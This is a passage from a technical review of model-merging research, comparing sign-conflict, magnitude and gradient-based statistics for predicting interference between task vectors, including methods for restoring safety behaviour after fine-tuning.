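| T0-3B with (IA)³ | 11 | 71.4 | 63.9 | 66.4 |
| T5-base | 7 | 82.8 | 73.2 | 73.9 |
| T5-large | 7 | 88.8 | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| CLIP, smaller | 8 | 90.5 | 71.8 | 73.6 |
| CLIP, larger | 8 | 94.2 | 84.5 | 86.0 |

TIES-Merging's gains are consistent, but small compared with the performance lost in merging. The best earlier methods score between 7.5 and 18.7 points below the separate models, and TIES-Merging recovers between 7 and 33 percent of that loss. With fixed settings instead of tuned ones, it beat the alternatives by 6.6 points on the smaller CLIP model, but on T5-base simply adding the task vectors scored higher, at 73.2 percent against 69.7.

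Tuning λ, which sets the overall size of the merged delta, improved scores more than resolving sign conflicts did. On validation data for T5-base, the full method scored 74.5 percent. Skipping the sign election and averaging all the remaining nonzero entries lowered the score to 73.1, and fixing λ at 1 instead of tuning it lowered the score to 72.0. For the (IA)³ models, skipping the election lowered the score by 1.1 points and fixing λ lowered it by 5.2.

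When Yadav and colleagues merged only two of the T5-large models, plain addition with a tuned λ kept almost all of the separate models' performance, even though it ignores sign conflicts and two task vectors generally have opposite signs at many weights. TIES-Merging outperformed plain addition only as the number of tasks grew. The engineer with a mathematics delta and a safety vector is also combining only two deltas.

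### Conflicts between models that learned the same task

An appendix to the TIES-Merging paper reports a result that is a problem for the sign test. For each of three tasks, Yadav and colleagues took ten public checkpoints of the language model BERT from different training runs and counted the weights at which the trimmed deltas disagreed in sign. They found about as much disagreement as between models for different tasks. The ten models for each task all have the same behaviour to preserve, so a conflict between behaviours cannot explain the opposite signs. The researchers suspect that large networks have many sets of weights that could do the same job, and that different runs can change the same weight in different directions and still reach equally good solutions.

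Their measure counts a weight as conflicting if at least one delta raised it and at least one lowered it, so it has a different chance level from the 50 percent that applies to a pair of untrimmed deltas. If each of n unrelated deltas keeps a random 20 percent of its entries, half of them positive, the expected share of conflicting weights is

1 − 2 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.8ⁿ.

If unrelated deltas each kept a random 20 percent of their entries, with random signs, two deltas would have conflicting signs at 2 percent of weights, and eleven would at 46 percent. Yadav and colleagues treat the rise in conflicts with the number of models as a reason to resolve them, but conflicts would also rise among unrelated deltas.

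Electing signs also made little difference when they merged the ten checkpoints of each task. Accuracy was 71.8 percent with plain addition and 72.2 percent with elected signs on one task, 86.0 and 86.8 on another, and 59.2 and 58.8 on WNLI, a small test of pronoun resolution.

### Comparing sizes, and a merge without any sign conflict

Merging can also go by size alone. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, add up all the task vectors and then ask which entries of the sum are still useful for one particular task. Their method, TALL-masks, keeps entry i for task t if

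|τₜ,ᵢ| ≥ λₜ · |τ_sum,ᵢ − τₜ,ᵢ|,

that is, if the task's own change is large enough compared with what all the other tasks add at that weight. With λₜ = 1, this choice brings the masked sum as close as possible to the task's own vector. Dropping an entry leaves an error of |τₜ,ᵢ|, keeping it leaves an error of |τ_sum,ᵢ − τₜ,ᵢ|, and the rule picks the smaller one.

This comparison does not use the signs. A task's entry of 1 passes if the other tasks add −0.5 in total, and fails if they add +3. Under TIES-Merging, the first case would be a conflict and the second harmless agreement.

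With these masks, Wang and colleagues recovered more than 99 percent of the separate models' accuracy on image tasks. Replacing 20 single-task models with one summed vector and 20 masks reduced storage from 57 to 8.2 gigabytes and kept 99.7 percent of the performance. The merged vector therefore still contained what each task needed. But each mask recovers only one task at a time, so the method doesn't produce a single model that performs every task. The researchers also chose each λₜ by measuring accuracy on that task.

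Dropping every weight that fewer than two masks select produces a single model. This raised the score of plain addition by 4.9 points on the 20 image tasks and that of TIES-Merging by 6.3 points on eight language tasks. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026) still uses such masks, for single tasks and for the consensus among them.

Before building the masks, Wang and colleagues tested the idea of sign conflict more directly. They randomly divided the weights of a CLIP model into eight equal groups and let each of eight tasks change only its own group. No two tasks changed the same weight, so the signs of their changes could not conflict. In the ordinary setting, the separate models averaged 92.8 percent accuracy and the merged model 71.5 percent. With separate groups, the figures were 89.8 and 68.8 percent. The merged model kept an average of 77.0 percent of each task's separate-model accuracy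 in the ordinary setting and 76.6 percent with separate groups.

This is strong evidence that merging can do heavy damage without any sign conflict. Wang and colleagues explain that the changes for other tasks alter the features a task relies on, even when its own weights stay the same. In the Taylor expansion, this effect corresponds to the terms that multiply an entry of one delta by an entry of another at a different weight. The experiment doesn't prove that opposite signs at the same weight are harmless, because restricting each task to an eighth of the weights may also change the deltas in other ways. But if these sign conflicts were the main cause of the damage in ordinary merging, removing them all should have helped.

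### Agreement between repeated fine-tunes

Machine unlearning removes specific knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. One approach fine-tunes a copy of the model on the data to forget, then subtracts the resulting weight change, called a task vector, from the original model. In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2024) fine-tune up to 30 copies with different training settings. They keep only the entries that have the same sign in all the task vectors, average them across the vectors, and subtract a multiple of the result from the original model. The data to forget should push a weight in the same direction in every run, while incidental effects of training should not.

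The main tests use eight image datasets and CLIP. Before the edit, the smallest model correctly classified 48.13 percent of the images in the datasets to be forgotten. Subtracting the best single task vector lowered this to 23.63 percent, subtracting the average of all the vectors to 22.50 percent, and NegMerge to 20.76 percent. In each case, Kim and colleagues chose λ so that accuracy on ImageNet, a general image collection, stayed around 60 percent. NegMerge also beat the best single vector by 1.0 to 2.9 points with seven sets of fine-tuning runs.

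The training method affected accuracy far more than the sorting did. With a linearised version of the same model, the best single vector lowered accuracy to 8.88 percent, and NegMerge lowered it to 8.03 percent.

Another experiment reversed the rule and subtracted only the entries on which the runs disagreed. Average accuracy over the eight datasets fell from 48.1 to 27.0 percent. Kim and colleagues rightly point out that this is less forgetting than the unanimous entries cause, but the entries that NegMerge discards still caused about three quarters as much on their own. One reason may be that a weight counts as conflicting even if 29 of 30 runs agree on it.

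On a dataset of car photographs, the weight changes from five runs had the same sign at about 44 percent of the trainable weights, compared with the 6 percent expected by chance. With 30 runs, they still all agreed at 18 percent. This is compatible with the BERT result because these runs shared their data and most of their settings, and differed mainly in how the program distorted the training images. Sign agreement therefore depends on how similar the training runs are, as well as on the task.

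Kim and colleagues also made an ordinary image classifier forget a random tenth of its training images, and compared the result with a model retrained without them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the average gap from the retrained model across four measures was 1.07 points for NegMerge and 1.62 for the best single vector. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes, the gaps were 17.46 and 17.54, so neither method came close to matching the retrained model. All these experiments use image models, and the researchers acknowledge that NegMerge lacks a theoretical justification.

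The most useful idea for the engineer may be to fine-tune several models on harmful answers and check which entries of the safety vector keep their sign across runs. This check would not show whether a conflict with one of those entries weakens refusals.

### A ratio of importance scores

Selective Synaptic Dampening needs neither signs nor deltas. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, compute the Fisher importance of each weight twice, once on the data to forget and once on all the training data. The method changes weight θᵢ only if

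F_forget,ᵢ > α · F_all,ᵢ,

and then multiplies it by λ · F_all,ᵢ / F_forget,ᵢ, or by 1 if that ratio is larger than 1. With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight that is 50 times as important for the data to forget as for the training data in general shrinks to a fiftieth of its value. A weight that is five times as important stays the same.

A single importance score is not enough to choose which weights to change, because most weights matter at least slightly for the data to forget, and many of these matter for everything else too. Foster and colleagues explain that setting them all to zero would ruin the model, so they use the ratio to select weights by relative importance and shrink them gradually. On image classifiers, they report results competitive with methods that retrain on the remaining data. An older method based on Fisher importance, which changes the whole model, took 50 to 250 times as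 long and performed worse.

The ratio also avoids one of the coordinate problems that affect plain importance scores. Rescaling a weight by c and compensating elsewhere changes both of its importance scores by a factor of 1/c², so their ratio stays the same, though mixing several coordinates can still change it. The ratio's main practical weakness is that it needs examples of both behaviours, and examples of harmful requests never cover all the requests a model might receive.

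### Comparing a delta with a fresh gradient

A delta's sign is only a rough guide to a loss, so one might compute the gradient of that loss instead. *Gradient-sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) does this in GradFix, a method for reusing a task vector τ from one fine-tuned release of a model on the next release. GradFix runs the new model on a few labelled examples and computes the gradient g of the task loss. It keeps an entry τᵢ only if it has the same sign as −gᵢ, then adds a multiple of the remaining vector to the new model.

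For each entry that GradFix keeps, the product gᵢτᵢ in the first-order term of the Taylor expansion is negative whenever the gradient is nonzero. If at least one kept entry has a nonzero gradient, the sum is also negative, so a small enough step lowers the loss on the examples. Comparing two finished deltas cannot guarantee this.

With few examples, the signs of the gradient are uncertain, so GradFix takes a majority vote for each weight. If a single example gives the right sign with probability p, and the examples are independent, the vote of N examples is right with probability at least

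1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²).

This bound can be weak. For p = 0.55, it guarantees only 39 percent with 100 examples, but more than 99 percent with 1,000.

The method still helps when very little data is available. Rinaldi and colleagues moved task vectors for five image tasks between two CLIP models trained on different data, using one labelled example per class. The table shows average accuracy on the five tasks.

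| Model | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| New model, unchanged | 54.45 |
| With the whole old task vector | 54.78 |
| Fine-tuned on the same few examples | 59.89 |
| With the old task vector after GradFix | 64.45 |
| With the old task vector, masked by the signs of the new model's own task vector | 85.71 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 94.73 |

In each case, accuracy on ImageNet-R, a separate image collection, stayed within about half a percentage point of the new model's 79.78 percent, so the gains did not come with a loss of this more general ability.

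The signs matter here, because accuracy was only 54.50 percent when random signs replaced the estimated ones. The vector also matters, because accuracy reached only 54.79 percent when Rinaldi and colleagues applied the same mask to random numbers with the mean and spread of the old task vector. Those masked random numbers also satisfy the first-order guarantee, so meeting the guarantee does not ensure a large improvement.

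They also tried multiplying each entry by max(0, tanh(τᵢρᵢ)), a factor that depends on size, where ρᵢ is the corresponding entry of the new model's task vector or of its negative gradient. This gave 55.25 percent with the new model's own task vector. They conclude that signs carry over between models but sizes don't. A simpler explanation may be that the factor was too small. With 2,000 steps at a learning rate of at most 0.00001, an entry can hardly exceed 0.02, so the product of two such entries is at most about 0.0004. Unless the researchers rescaled the numbers first, the factor shrinks the whole update to almost nothing, and the experiment is weak evidence about whether sizes are informative.

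They then measured how often the estimated signs matched those of the new model's own task vector. Across layers, tasks and numbers of examples, the signs matched about 35 to 50 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. Tied votes and zero gradients may explain some of the shortfall. The mask still raised accuracy by ten points, probably because a few weights with large gradients matter more than the many with small ones, as they do in the dot product.

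An engineer could adapt the idea by computing the gradient of a safety loss at the fine-tuned model. This gradient reflects the effect of the whole delta through the loss's curvature, so it is more informative than the signs of a safety vector, but only for small edits near that model.

### The sign test applied to safety

RESTA, the method of Bhardwaj and colleagues, performs safety realignment without sorting. It adds a multiple of the safety vector to every weight of the fine-tuned model, which gives θ₀ + d + λs. Wu and colleagues object that such an edit can damage weights on which the new skill depends. Their own method, IRR, which stands for "identify, remove, recalibrate", undoes only part of d:

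1. Take as candidates all entries with dᵢsᵢ ≤ 0.
2. Rank the candidates by their Fisher importance for refusals in the original chat model, and select the top ρ percent.
3. Set the selected entries of d to zero.
4. Adjust the remaining weights to compensate for the loss of skill.

The last step uses a formula from network pruning. For each deleted entry dᵢ, the method changes the remaining weights by

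−(dᵢ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) · H⁻¹₍:,ᵢ₎,

where H is a Hessian estimated from examples of the new task and H⁻¹₍:,ᵢ₎ is column i of its inverse. This is the adjustment that keeps the task loss lowest after the deletion, if the loss is quadratic and was at its minimum.

In the earlier two-weight model, the sign test deletes the second entry of the harmless delta (0.3, −0.3), and recalibration then lowers the first entry to 0.15. This recovers slightly more than half of the lost improvement in mathematics and reduces the safety loss from 0.045 to about 0.011. Recalibration can therefore reduce the damage from a false alarm, although leaving the delta unchanged would have been better.

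Wu and colleagues tested IRR on Llama-2-7b-chat after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Their safety score is the percentage of answers that a moderation model judges harmless, and their jailbreak score is the same percentage for prompts designed to get around refusals. Safe LoRA, one of the methods they compare, projects the delta onto directions derived from the safety vector. DARE deletes random entries of the delta and enlarges the rest to compensate.

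| Model | Safety | Jailbreak safety | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 99.95 | 82.96 | – |
| Fine-tuned on GSM8K | 80.12 | 35.25 | 43.06 |
| DARE | 80.20 | 34.51 | 42.99 |
| Safe LoRA | 99.91 | 82.93 | 22.61 |
| RESTA | 99.26 | 76.98 | 41.93 |
| IRR | 99.56 | 79.65 | 42.91 |

IRR restores most of the lost safety and loses almost no accuracy in mathematics, but RESTA comes close. The two methods' mathematics scores differ by 13 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, or about 1 point, and the standard error of either score is about 1.4 points.

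The advantage is clearer for two other fine-tuned models. After training on programming tasks, IRR kept 18.96 of the model's 19.02 points on coding, while RESTA kept 14.88, and the two had similar safety. After training on Chinese instructions, IRR scored 37.08 on a Chinese exam and RESTA scored 33.03. Their safety scores were the same, but RESTA resisted jailbreaks better, scoring 88.92 to IRR's 85.31.

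The figures for Safe LoRA, including the 22.61 for mathematics, all appear again in the results for the Chinese model, so at least one set is probably a copying error. The programming model, which has different figures, also lost a lot of skill under Safe LoRA, scoring 11.89 on coding.

IRR is not a test of the weights alone. Its importance scores come from running the model on harmful questions, and its recalibration uses examples of the task. Good results therefore can't show that the signs and sizes of d are enough to separate the two behaviours. Nor does IRR pick out a small set of culprits. Wu and colleagues set ρ to 60 percent for mathematics, 10 for programming and 80 for Chinese. If about half of all signs conflict, as they would by chance, this means resetting about 30, 5 and 40 percent of the delta. (For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA, they used only 1 to 5 percent of the candidates.)

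Any reset moves the weights back towards θ₀, so the results also need a control for that movement. DARE doesn't provide one, because enlarging the remaining entries cancels the movement on average. A better comparison is Wu and colleagues' ablation, which reset randomly chosen entries. This also improved safety, but usually with a large loss of skill. Choosing entries by sign and importance therefore mainly reduced the skill lost in the repair. The ablation is not a norm-matched control, because the random edits were not matched in size to the selected ones.

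Another ablation kept the importance scores and dropped the sign rule. Skill again fell considerably as safety rose, which is the most direct evidence from this work that the signs help. But Wu and colleagues report this result only as curves of skill against safety, and the curves with and without signs cover different ranges. At ρ = 100, the full method resets only the conflicting entries, while the version without signs resets the whole delta and returns to the original chat model, so the curves are comparable only at equal safety. Neither ablation kept the scores and replaced the signs with random ones, so some of the benefit could come from leaving any large part of the delta unchanged. Dropping the recalibration step made a relatively minor difference.

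They also made a new safety vector from another 1,000 harmful questions and answers, and IRR still outperformed RESTA. They infer that the choice of safety vector doesn't affect the method's effectiveness. This is reassuring for practical use, although both sets of questions came from the same collection. But if the two vectors differ in sign at many weights, as separate runs on one task often do, the exact signs can't matter very much.

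Removing harmful behaviour is harder when the fine-tuning data itself contains harmful answers. Wu and colleagues mixed 1,000 of them into GSM8K and again found a better balance of safety and skill than with RESTA. For this experiment, they added a variant that first resets all the conflicting entries and then also resets entries that had passed the sign test. The second step would help only if the sign test had missed some harmful changes.

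They warn that users may wrongly assume a repaired model is completely safe. In their own tests, the repaired mathematics model gave harmless answers to 99.56 percent of plain harmful requests, but to only 59.56 percent of jailbreak prompts from GPTFuzzer, which generates such prompts automatically.

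## Do sign and size statistics predict which behaviours interfere?

Several research groups have computed statistics on the weight changes of fine-tuned models and then measured what the merged models can do. None found that sign conflict, where two models push the same weights in opposite directions, predicted how much performance the merge lost. The overall size of the weight changes was a better predictor, at least for outright collapse. These results count against the usual explanation for failed merges, which is that opposing changes cancel, so pairs with more sign conflict should lose more performance. TIES-Merging is based on that explanation, and the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* recommends the sign conflict rate as an early warning.

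### Four conflict statistics and 28 pairs of models

Cao and colleagues took four statistics from the merging literature. For two task vectors a and b, they are:

- the magnitude change ratio, Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ| / Σ(|aᵢ| + |bᵢ|)
- the sign change ratio, the share of weights at which aᵢ and bᵢ do not have the same sign
- the conflicting magnitude change ratio, which sums |aᵢ − bᵢ| only over the weights with different signs and divides by the same total
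- the cosine similarity

In the earlier four-weight example, with a = (1, 1, 1, 4) and b = (−1, −1, −1, 1), the values are 0.82, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.11.

Most of their experiments merge eight models at a time. They combined 64 public LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B into 25 groups. They also fine-tuned eight base models, with 300 million to 14 billion parameters, on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of short language-understanding tests. Merging collapse was common, with at least one task losing more than 30 percent of its score in two thirds of the LoRA groups. Only one group stayed within 10 percent of the original models. The choice of tasks mattered far more than the choice of merging method.

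If sign conflicts caused these losses, TIES-Merging should have lost less than plain averaging. On the GLUE tasks, it lost less on three of the eight base models, by at most 0.7 points, and more on the other five, by up to 9.7 points. Its settings may explain some of this, since tuning the scaling factor mattered more than electing signs in Yadav and colleagues' ablations.

Cao and colleagues ran a much smaller test of the four statistics. They used five methods to merge all 28 pairs of the eight GLUE versions of Qwen2.5-3B, and tested whether each statistic correlated with the loss. They give p-values, which for 28 pairs also determine how strong the correlations were.

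| Statistic | p-values across the five methods | Implied strength of the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude change ratio | 0.085 to 0.834 | 0.33 to 0.04 |
| Sign change ratio | 0.379 to 0.882 | 0.17 to 0.03 |
| Conflicting magnitude change ratio | 0.156 to 0.979 | 0.28 to 0.01 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.262 to 0.635 | 0.22 to 0.09 |
| Hidden-state distance | 0.001 to 0.145 | about 0.6 to 0.28 |

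None of the weight statistics correlated significantly with merging loss under any method. They could still be related to the loss, as Cao and colleagues concede. With 28 pairs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.37 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The strongest correlation for the sign change ratio was 0.17, which is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5. But even a correlation of 0.5 would explain only a quarter of the variation in merging loss, so the data count against sign conflict as the main cause.

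The measure in the last row of the table compares the models' hidden states, the internal vectors that a model computes and uses to produce its output. Cao and colleagues ran both models of a pair on the same 40 inputs, five from each task, and averaged the distance between their last-layer hidden states. This distance correlated significantly with the loss for every method except DARE.

They also offer a theoretical reason. If two models' hidden states are a distance Δ apart, any merged model must be at least Δ/2 away from one of them. This bound is correct, but a merged model needs to match each specialist only on that specialist's own task, while Δ is measured on inputs from all eight tasks. A large Δ could therefore come from inputs on which only one of the two models needs to be right.

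The correlation may depend heavily on two tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the hidden states for WNLI, the small test of pronoun resolution, had a similarity of at most 0.45 to those for any other task. For QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same, the maximum was 0.51. The other tasks all had similarities of at least 0.54 with one another. WNLI and QQP also lost the most when all eight models were averaged, and 13 of the 28 pairs include at least one of them. The pairs also aren't independent, because each model belongs to seven of them.

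On WNLI, a task with two possible answers, averaging lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84.5 to 12.7 percent. A model that had merely lost the skill would score about 50 percent, so the result suggests that the merged model still distinguished the two cases but swapped their labels.

### Interference as a failure to add up

Accuracy after merging is a coarse measure of interference. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, instead measure how far the effects of two task vectors fail to add up. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Let ℓ(α, β) be the logits after adding α times one task vector and β times the other. If the vectors did not interact, the logits would be

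ℓ_add(α, β) = ℓ(α, 0) + ℓ(0, β) − ℓ(0, 0).

Suppose a token has a logit of 1 in the base model, 3 after adding a code vector and 2 after adding a safety vector. The additive prediction for the merged model is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The interaction ratio compares the merged model's probabilities with this prediction:

R = average JSD(merged, additive prediction) / average JSD(merged, base).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two probability distributions are and is zero if they are identical. The averages cover 60 prompts and 36 combinations of α and β, and use only the first token of the answer. Zhu and colleagues first rescaled all the task vectors to the same length, so differences in overall size can't explain their main results.

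In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the interaction ratio on code prompts was 8.5 percent for the code and safety vectors and 2.5 percent for the code and mathematics vectors. On mathematics prompts, the two pairs had almost the same ratio, 3.0 and 2.9 percent. Prompt format also changed the results. A statistic computed from weights alone gives one value per pair of models, so it cannot reproduce a difference that appears only on some prompts.

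Zhu and colleagues then trained adapters for summarisation and translation, having predicted that each would interact more with safety or instruction-following than with mathematics. All eight comparisons came out as predicted, but with so few tasks, assigning them to the predicted groups at random would do as well one time in twelve. They also computed cosines, overlaps between subspaces, and the rate of sign conflicts among entries that are non-negligible in both vectors. They report that measures like these failed to predict how new pairs would interact, but they give no correlations, so it is hard to tell how badly the measures failed.

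Two comparisons are stronger evidence against the idea that disagreement in weights means interference. A code vector combined with a random direction of the same length had an interaction ratio of only 0.1 to 0.5 percent, even though the two should have opposite signs at half of the weights. The random direction probably has little effect on the model's behaviour, which leaves little for the code vector to interact with. Two task vectors from separate training runs on the same code data had a ratio of 9.3 percent, the highest average of any combination on code prompts in this comparison. Zhu and colleagues had expected this ratio to be among the lowest. They warn that it partly reflects curvature, because the merged model moves about twice as far towards the same task.

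There was little evidence of this in the weights. Pairs of task vectors for the same task had an average cosine only 0.018 higher than pairs for different tasks. Under the Gaussian formula from the section on mathematics, that difference changes the expected sign conflict rate by about 0.6 percentage points.

A companion study, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), used six of the 15 possible task pairs for calibration and held out the other nine. In the held-out pairs, the cosine between task vectors had a rank correlation of 0.25 with the measured interaction. The cross-term, a measure of non-additivity inside the network, had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.65. It equals the merged model's activations at a layer, minus those of the two single-task models, plus those of the base model. With nine pairs, even 0.65 is not statistically significant.

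It is also unclear how much the interaction matters for performance. Zhu studied two settings in which merging had ruined the model's answers, and removed the entire cross-term from the activations. In the smaller model, removing it at the last layer did not change the collapsed code score in any of the three runs. In a model with 7 billion parameters, removing it recovered at most 4 percent of the loss. Zhu concludes that the individual task vectors cause the collapse and that their interaction only accompanies it. A weight statistic could therefore predict the interaction ratio perfectly and still fail to predict which merges collapse.

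### Large updates and outright collapse

If individual updates cause the damage, their size should help predict it. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, using 22 merges from four model families. They call a merge destructive if the merged model's average score on six benchmarks falls more than 10 points below the base model's, or if it becomes very bad at predicting ordinary text. Seven merges were destructive, and the other 15 scored no more than a point below the base model.

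Their main statistic is the variance of the updates at each weight. If K models have changes x₁ to x_K there, the variance is

I = average of xₖ² − (average of xₖ)².

The first part is called the total power, and the variance is how much of it averaging removes. The score for a merge is c·√(Ī/K), where Ī is the mean variance over the merged weights and c is the factor that multiplies the averaged update (1/K by default).

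The variance depends on both disagreement and size. For two models it equals (x₁ − x₂)²/4, so changes of 0.01 and −0.01, which are small and conflict in sign, have the same variance as changes of 0.10 and 0.08, which are large and agree. For two updates of equal length with cosine r, the variance is (1 − r)/2 times the total power. Raising r from 0 to 0.3 reduces the score by only 16 percent, while the scores of the 22 merges range over a factor of more than a thousand, so the score mostly measures size.

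Lee and colleagues compared the variance score with other statistics by measuring how often a destructive merge had a higher value than a harmless one. Chance would give 50 percent. The result was 98 percent for the variance score and 100 percent for both the total power and the size of the average update. It was 8 percent for the share of power lost through averaging, which closely tracks sign disagreement, and 25 percent for the cancellation ratio, which is the share of the variance that comes from opposite signs. Merges with more sign conflict were therefore less likely to be destructive.

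Some individual merges make the reason clearer. The scores are multiplied by 1,000, and the last two columns are averages over the six benchmarks, in percent.

| Merge | Cancellation ratio | Variance score | Base model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B Math and Coder | 0.293 | 4.25 | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Math, Coder and Instruct | 0.443 | 0.042 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| Eight small fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B | 0.720 | 0.003 | 68.1 | 68.0 |
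| Qwen2.5-7B Coder and Coder-Instruct | 0.013 | 0.190 | 68.1 | 39.3 |
| Tulu-3 and its preference-trained version | 0.003 | 0.002 | 59.3 | 64.5 |

Coder and Coder-Instruct have almost no conflict, but their merge collapsed. Tulu-3 and its preference-trained version have even less, and their merge did well. The eight small fine-tunes have the most conflict, yet merging them did no harm. In the three-model merge, Lee and colleagues rescaled every update to the length of the shortest. This made the same Math and Coder updates much smaller without changing their signs, and the merge no longer collapsed.

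They also varied c, the factor that multiplies the averaged update, for the Math and Coder merge. The average score was 63.4 percent at c = 0.3, 49.5 at 0.5, 35.1 at 0.7 and 28.8 at 1. All four merges have the same sign conflict rate and cosine, because scaling by a positive factor changes neither. The two updates disagree in sign at about 42 percent of weights, close to the 41.6 percent that the Gaussian formula gives for their average cosine of 0.26. The score therefore collapsed as c increased, even though the conflict rate was below the 50 percent expected for unrelated updates.

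Treating sign conflict as reassuring would be a mistake, because the number of models in a merge distorts the comparison. If K unrelated updates have equal lengths, averaging removes 1 − 1/K of their power, which is half for two models and seven eighths for eight. Larger groups therefore look more conflicted, and they also receive a smaller c. All seven destructive merges had two models, while four of the harmless ones had three or more. When only two-model merges are compared, the destructive merge had the higher cancellation ratio in 34 percent of destructive–harmless pairs, up from 25 percent for all merges. With so few merges, that result is compatible with no relation between cancellation and damage.

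The evidence for size includes predictions made in advance. Lee and colleagues set a threshold on the variance score after nine merges, then predicted 14 outcomes, 12 of them correctly. Calling every merge harmless would have been correct for nine of the 14, so the improvement is meaningful but based on few cases. Across the 22 merges, the threshold flagged five of the seven destructive ones and none of the harmless ones.

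Both wrong predictions were false passes. One was the merge of Coder and Coder-Instruct, whose updates are large but mostly shared, so their variance is small. The other was the merge of a mathematics model and a finance model. Total power flags both, but the researchers compared it with the other statistics after they knew the outcomes. They also use the variance to set the strength of a repair method.

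One of the successful predictions concerned two models that Lee and colleagues trained themselves, one on Japanese web text and one on medical abstracts. After each had trained on a billion tokens, merging them did no harm. After roughly another billion at five times the learning rate, each model was better at its own subject, but the merged model scored 35.8 percent, compared with 56.1 percent for the base model. Useful training can produce large updates, so using size to decide which updates to remove may delete what an engineer wants to keep.

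The sample of 22 merges has limited variety. Five of the seven destructive merges include a Qwen2.5 Coder model, and none of the 28 additional public pairs, all without a code model, reached half the threshold. By default, the merges changed only the feed-forward layers and left the attention layers at their base values. Coder's new feed-forward weights may work badly with the base attention weights, which would make large updates look more destructive than they are in a full merge.

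### The size of single entries

The total size of an update is one number for the whole model, so it can't show which entries to remove. A magnitude test works only if the size of each entry is informative. In *Bridging Training and Merging Through Momentum-Aware Optimization*, Moayedikia and Troncoso (2025) compare ranking entries by size with ranking them by a score that also uses curvature. They fine-tuned the small language model BERT on four GLUE tasks, kept only the highest-ranked entries of each task vector, and reset the rest. The size ranking uses dᵢ², and the other score multiplies dᵢ² by an estimate of the curvature at that weight, much like the product Fᵢdᵢ² from the Taylor expansion for weights that do not interact.

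They report that the alternative did better when only 1 to 10 percent of the entries remained, but the figures are unreliable. For MRPC, a paraphrase test, the results table lists scores of 83.8 and 35.7 percent with 1 percent of the entries, while the discussion gives 11.4 and 4.9. For CoLA, a grammar test, one ranking scores higher in the table and the other scores higher in the discussion. In both the table and the discussion, the rankings gave similar results once 20 percent of the entries remained, the share that TIES-Merging keeps by default.

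Moayedikia and Troncoso also merged the four models. Plain averaging scored 58.8 percent, TIES-Merging 66.4 and their curvature-based version 67.5. Nearly all of the 1.1-point gain over TIES-Merging came from CoLA. On the textual entailment task, those two methods differed by one of 277 validation examples. The larger gain of TIES-Merging over plain averaging seems to support electing signs, but it may also be an effect of size, because plain averaging shrinks changes that only one model made.

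### Gradients, training data and prior knowledge

*Demystifying Mergeability* is the broadest comparison of predictors. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned two CLIP image models on 20 classification tasks, merged all 190 task pairs for each model, and fitted a weighted sum of 28 measures to the accuracy of the merged models. They fitted the sum without one task, then tested it on the pairs that included that task. Predicted and actual accuracy had a correlation of 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the model and merging method. The 28 measures don't include a sign conflict rate, so the study is not direct evidence about the sign test.

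The most consistent predictor was the distance between the two models' loss gradients, computed on ten examples per task. A greater distance correlated with a worse merge for all five methods and both models. Leaving out all the gradient measures lowered the average correlation by 0.15 for one model and 0.13 for the other. Leaving out the measures that compare task vectors directly, including their cosine, lowered it by only about 0.01. This fits the Taylor expansion, in which the effect of a weight change on a loss depends on that loss's gradient.

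Size seems to matter here too. Gradient distance, which depends on the gradients' length as well as their direction, had more than ten times the weight of gradient cosine in the fitted sum. The weight for the distance between task vectors also kept the same sign across all methods and both models, while the weight for their cosine did not. But many of the measures overlap, so the fitted weights are only a rough guide to which ones matter.

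A correlation with weight similarity can also have a trivial cause. Gilestro (2026) tested six predictors of how badly two models merge, using 39 pairs of LoRA adapters, in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, which applies population genetics to generations of models. In some pairs, the two models had learned contradictory conventions for the same questions, and in others they had trained for longer on different tasks. At first, the cosine between the weight changes looked like the best predictor, with a positive rank correlation of 0.60, so models with more similar changes tended to merge worse.

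The models with contradictory conventions had also trained on the same prompts, which makes weight changes more alike. Gilestro therefore added pairs that shared prompts and used the same convention. With these pairs included, the cosine's correlation fell to 0.03. The earlier correlation had reflected shared training data, which coincided with conflict in the first set of pairs. The sign conflict rate was not among the six predictors, but it depends on much the same information as the cosine and should have the same problem. Gilestro knows of no earlier study of merge prediction that controlled for shared training data.

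Comparing the models' answers before merging worked better. How often they differed had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the damage, but the pairs came from only 13 training conditions, and the differences between predictors were not significant. In a clear case of conflict, Gilestro trained two models to sort lists in opposite directions when the prompt did not specify one. At full conflict, the merged models scored between 2 and 16 percent on these questions, while the separate models scored 23 to 25 percent. The reversed WNLI answers in Cao and colleagues' merges may have a similar cause, since several GLUE tasks ask for a yes-or-no judgment in slightly different forms.

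In the same study, training adapters on unrelated tasks for 12 epochs instead of one improved their merges from 76 to 95 percent. This seems to contradict the finding that longer training leads to collapse, but the updates were probably still small. Lee and colleagues needed a billion tokens and then a higher learning rate to push their two models over the threshold.

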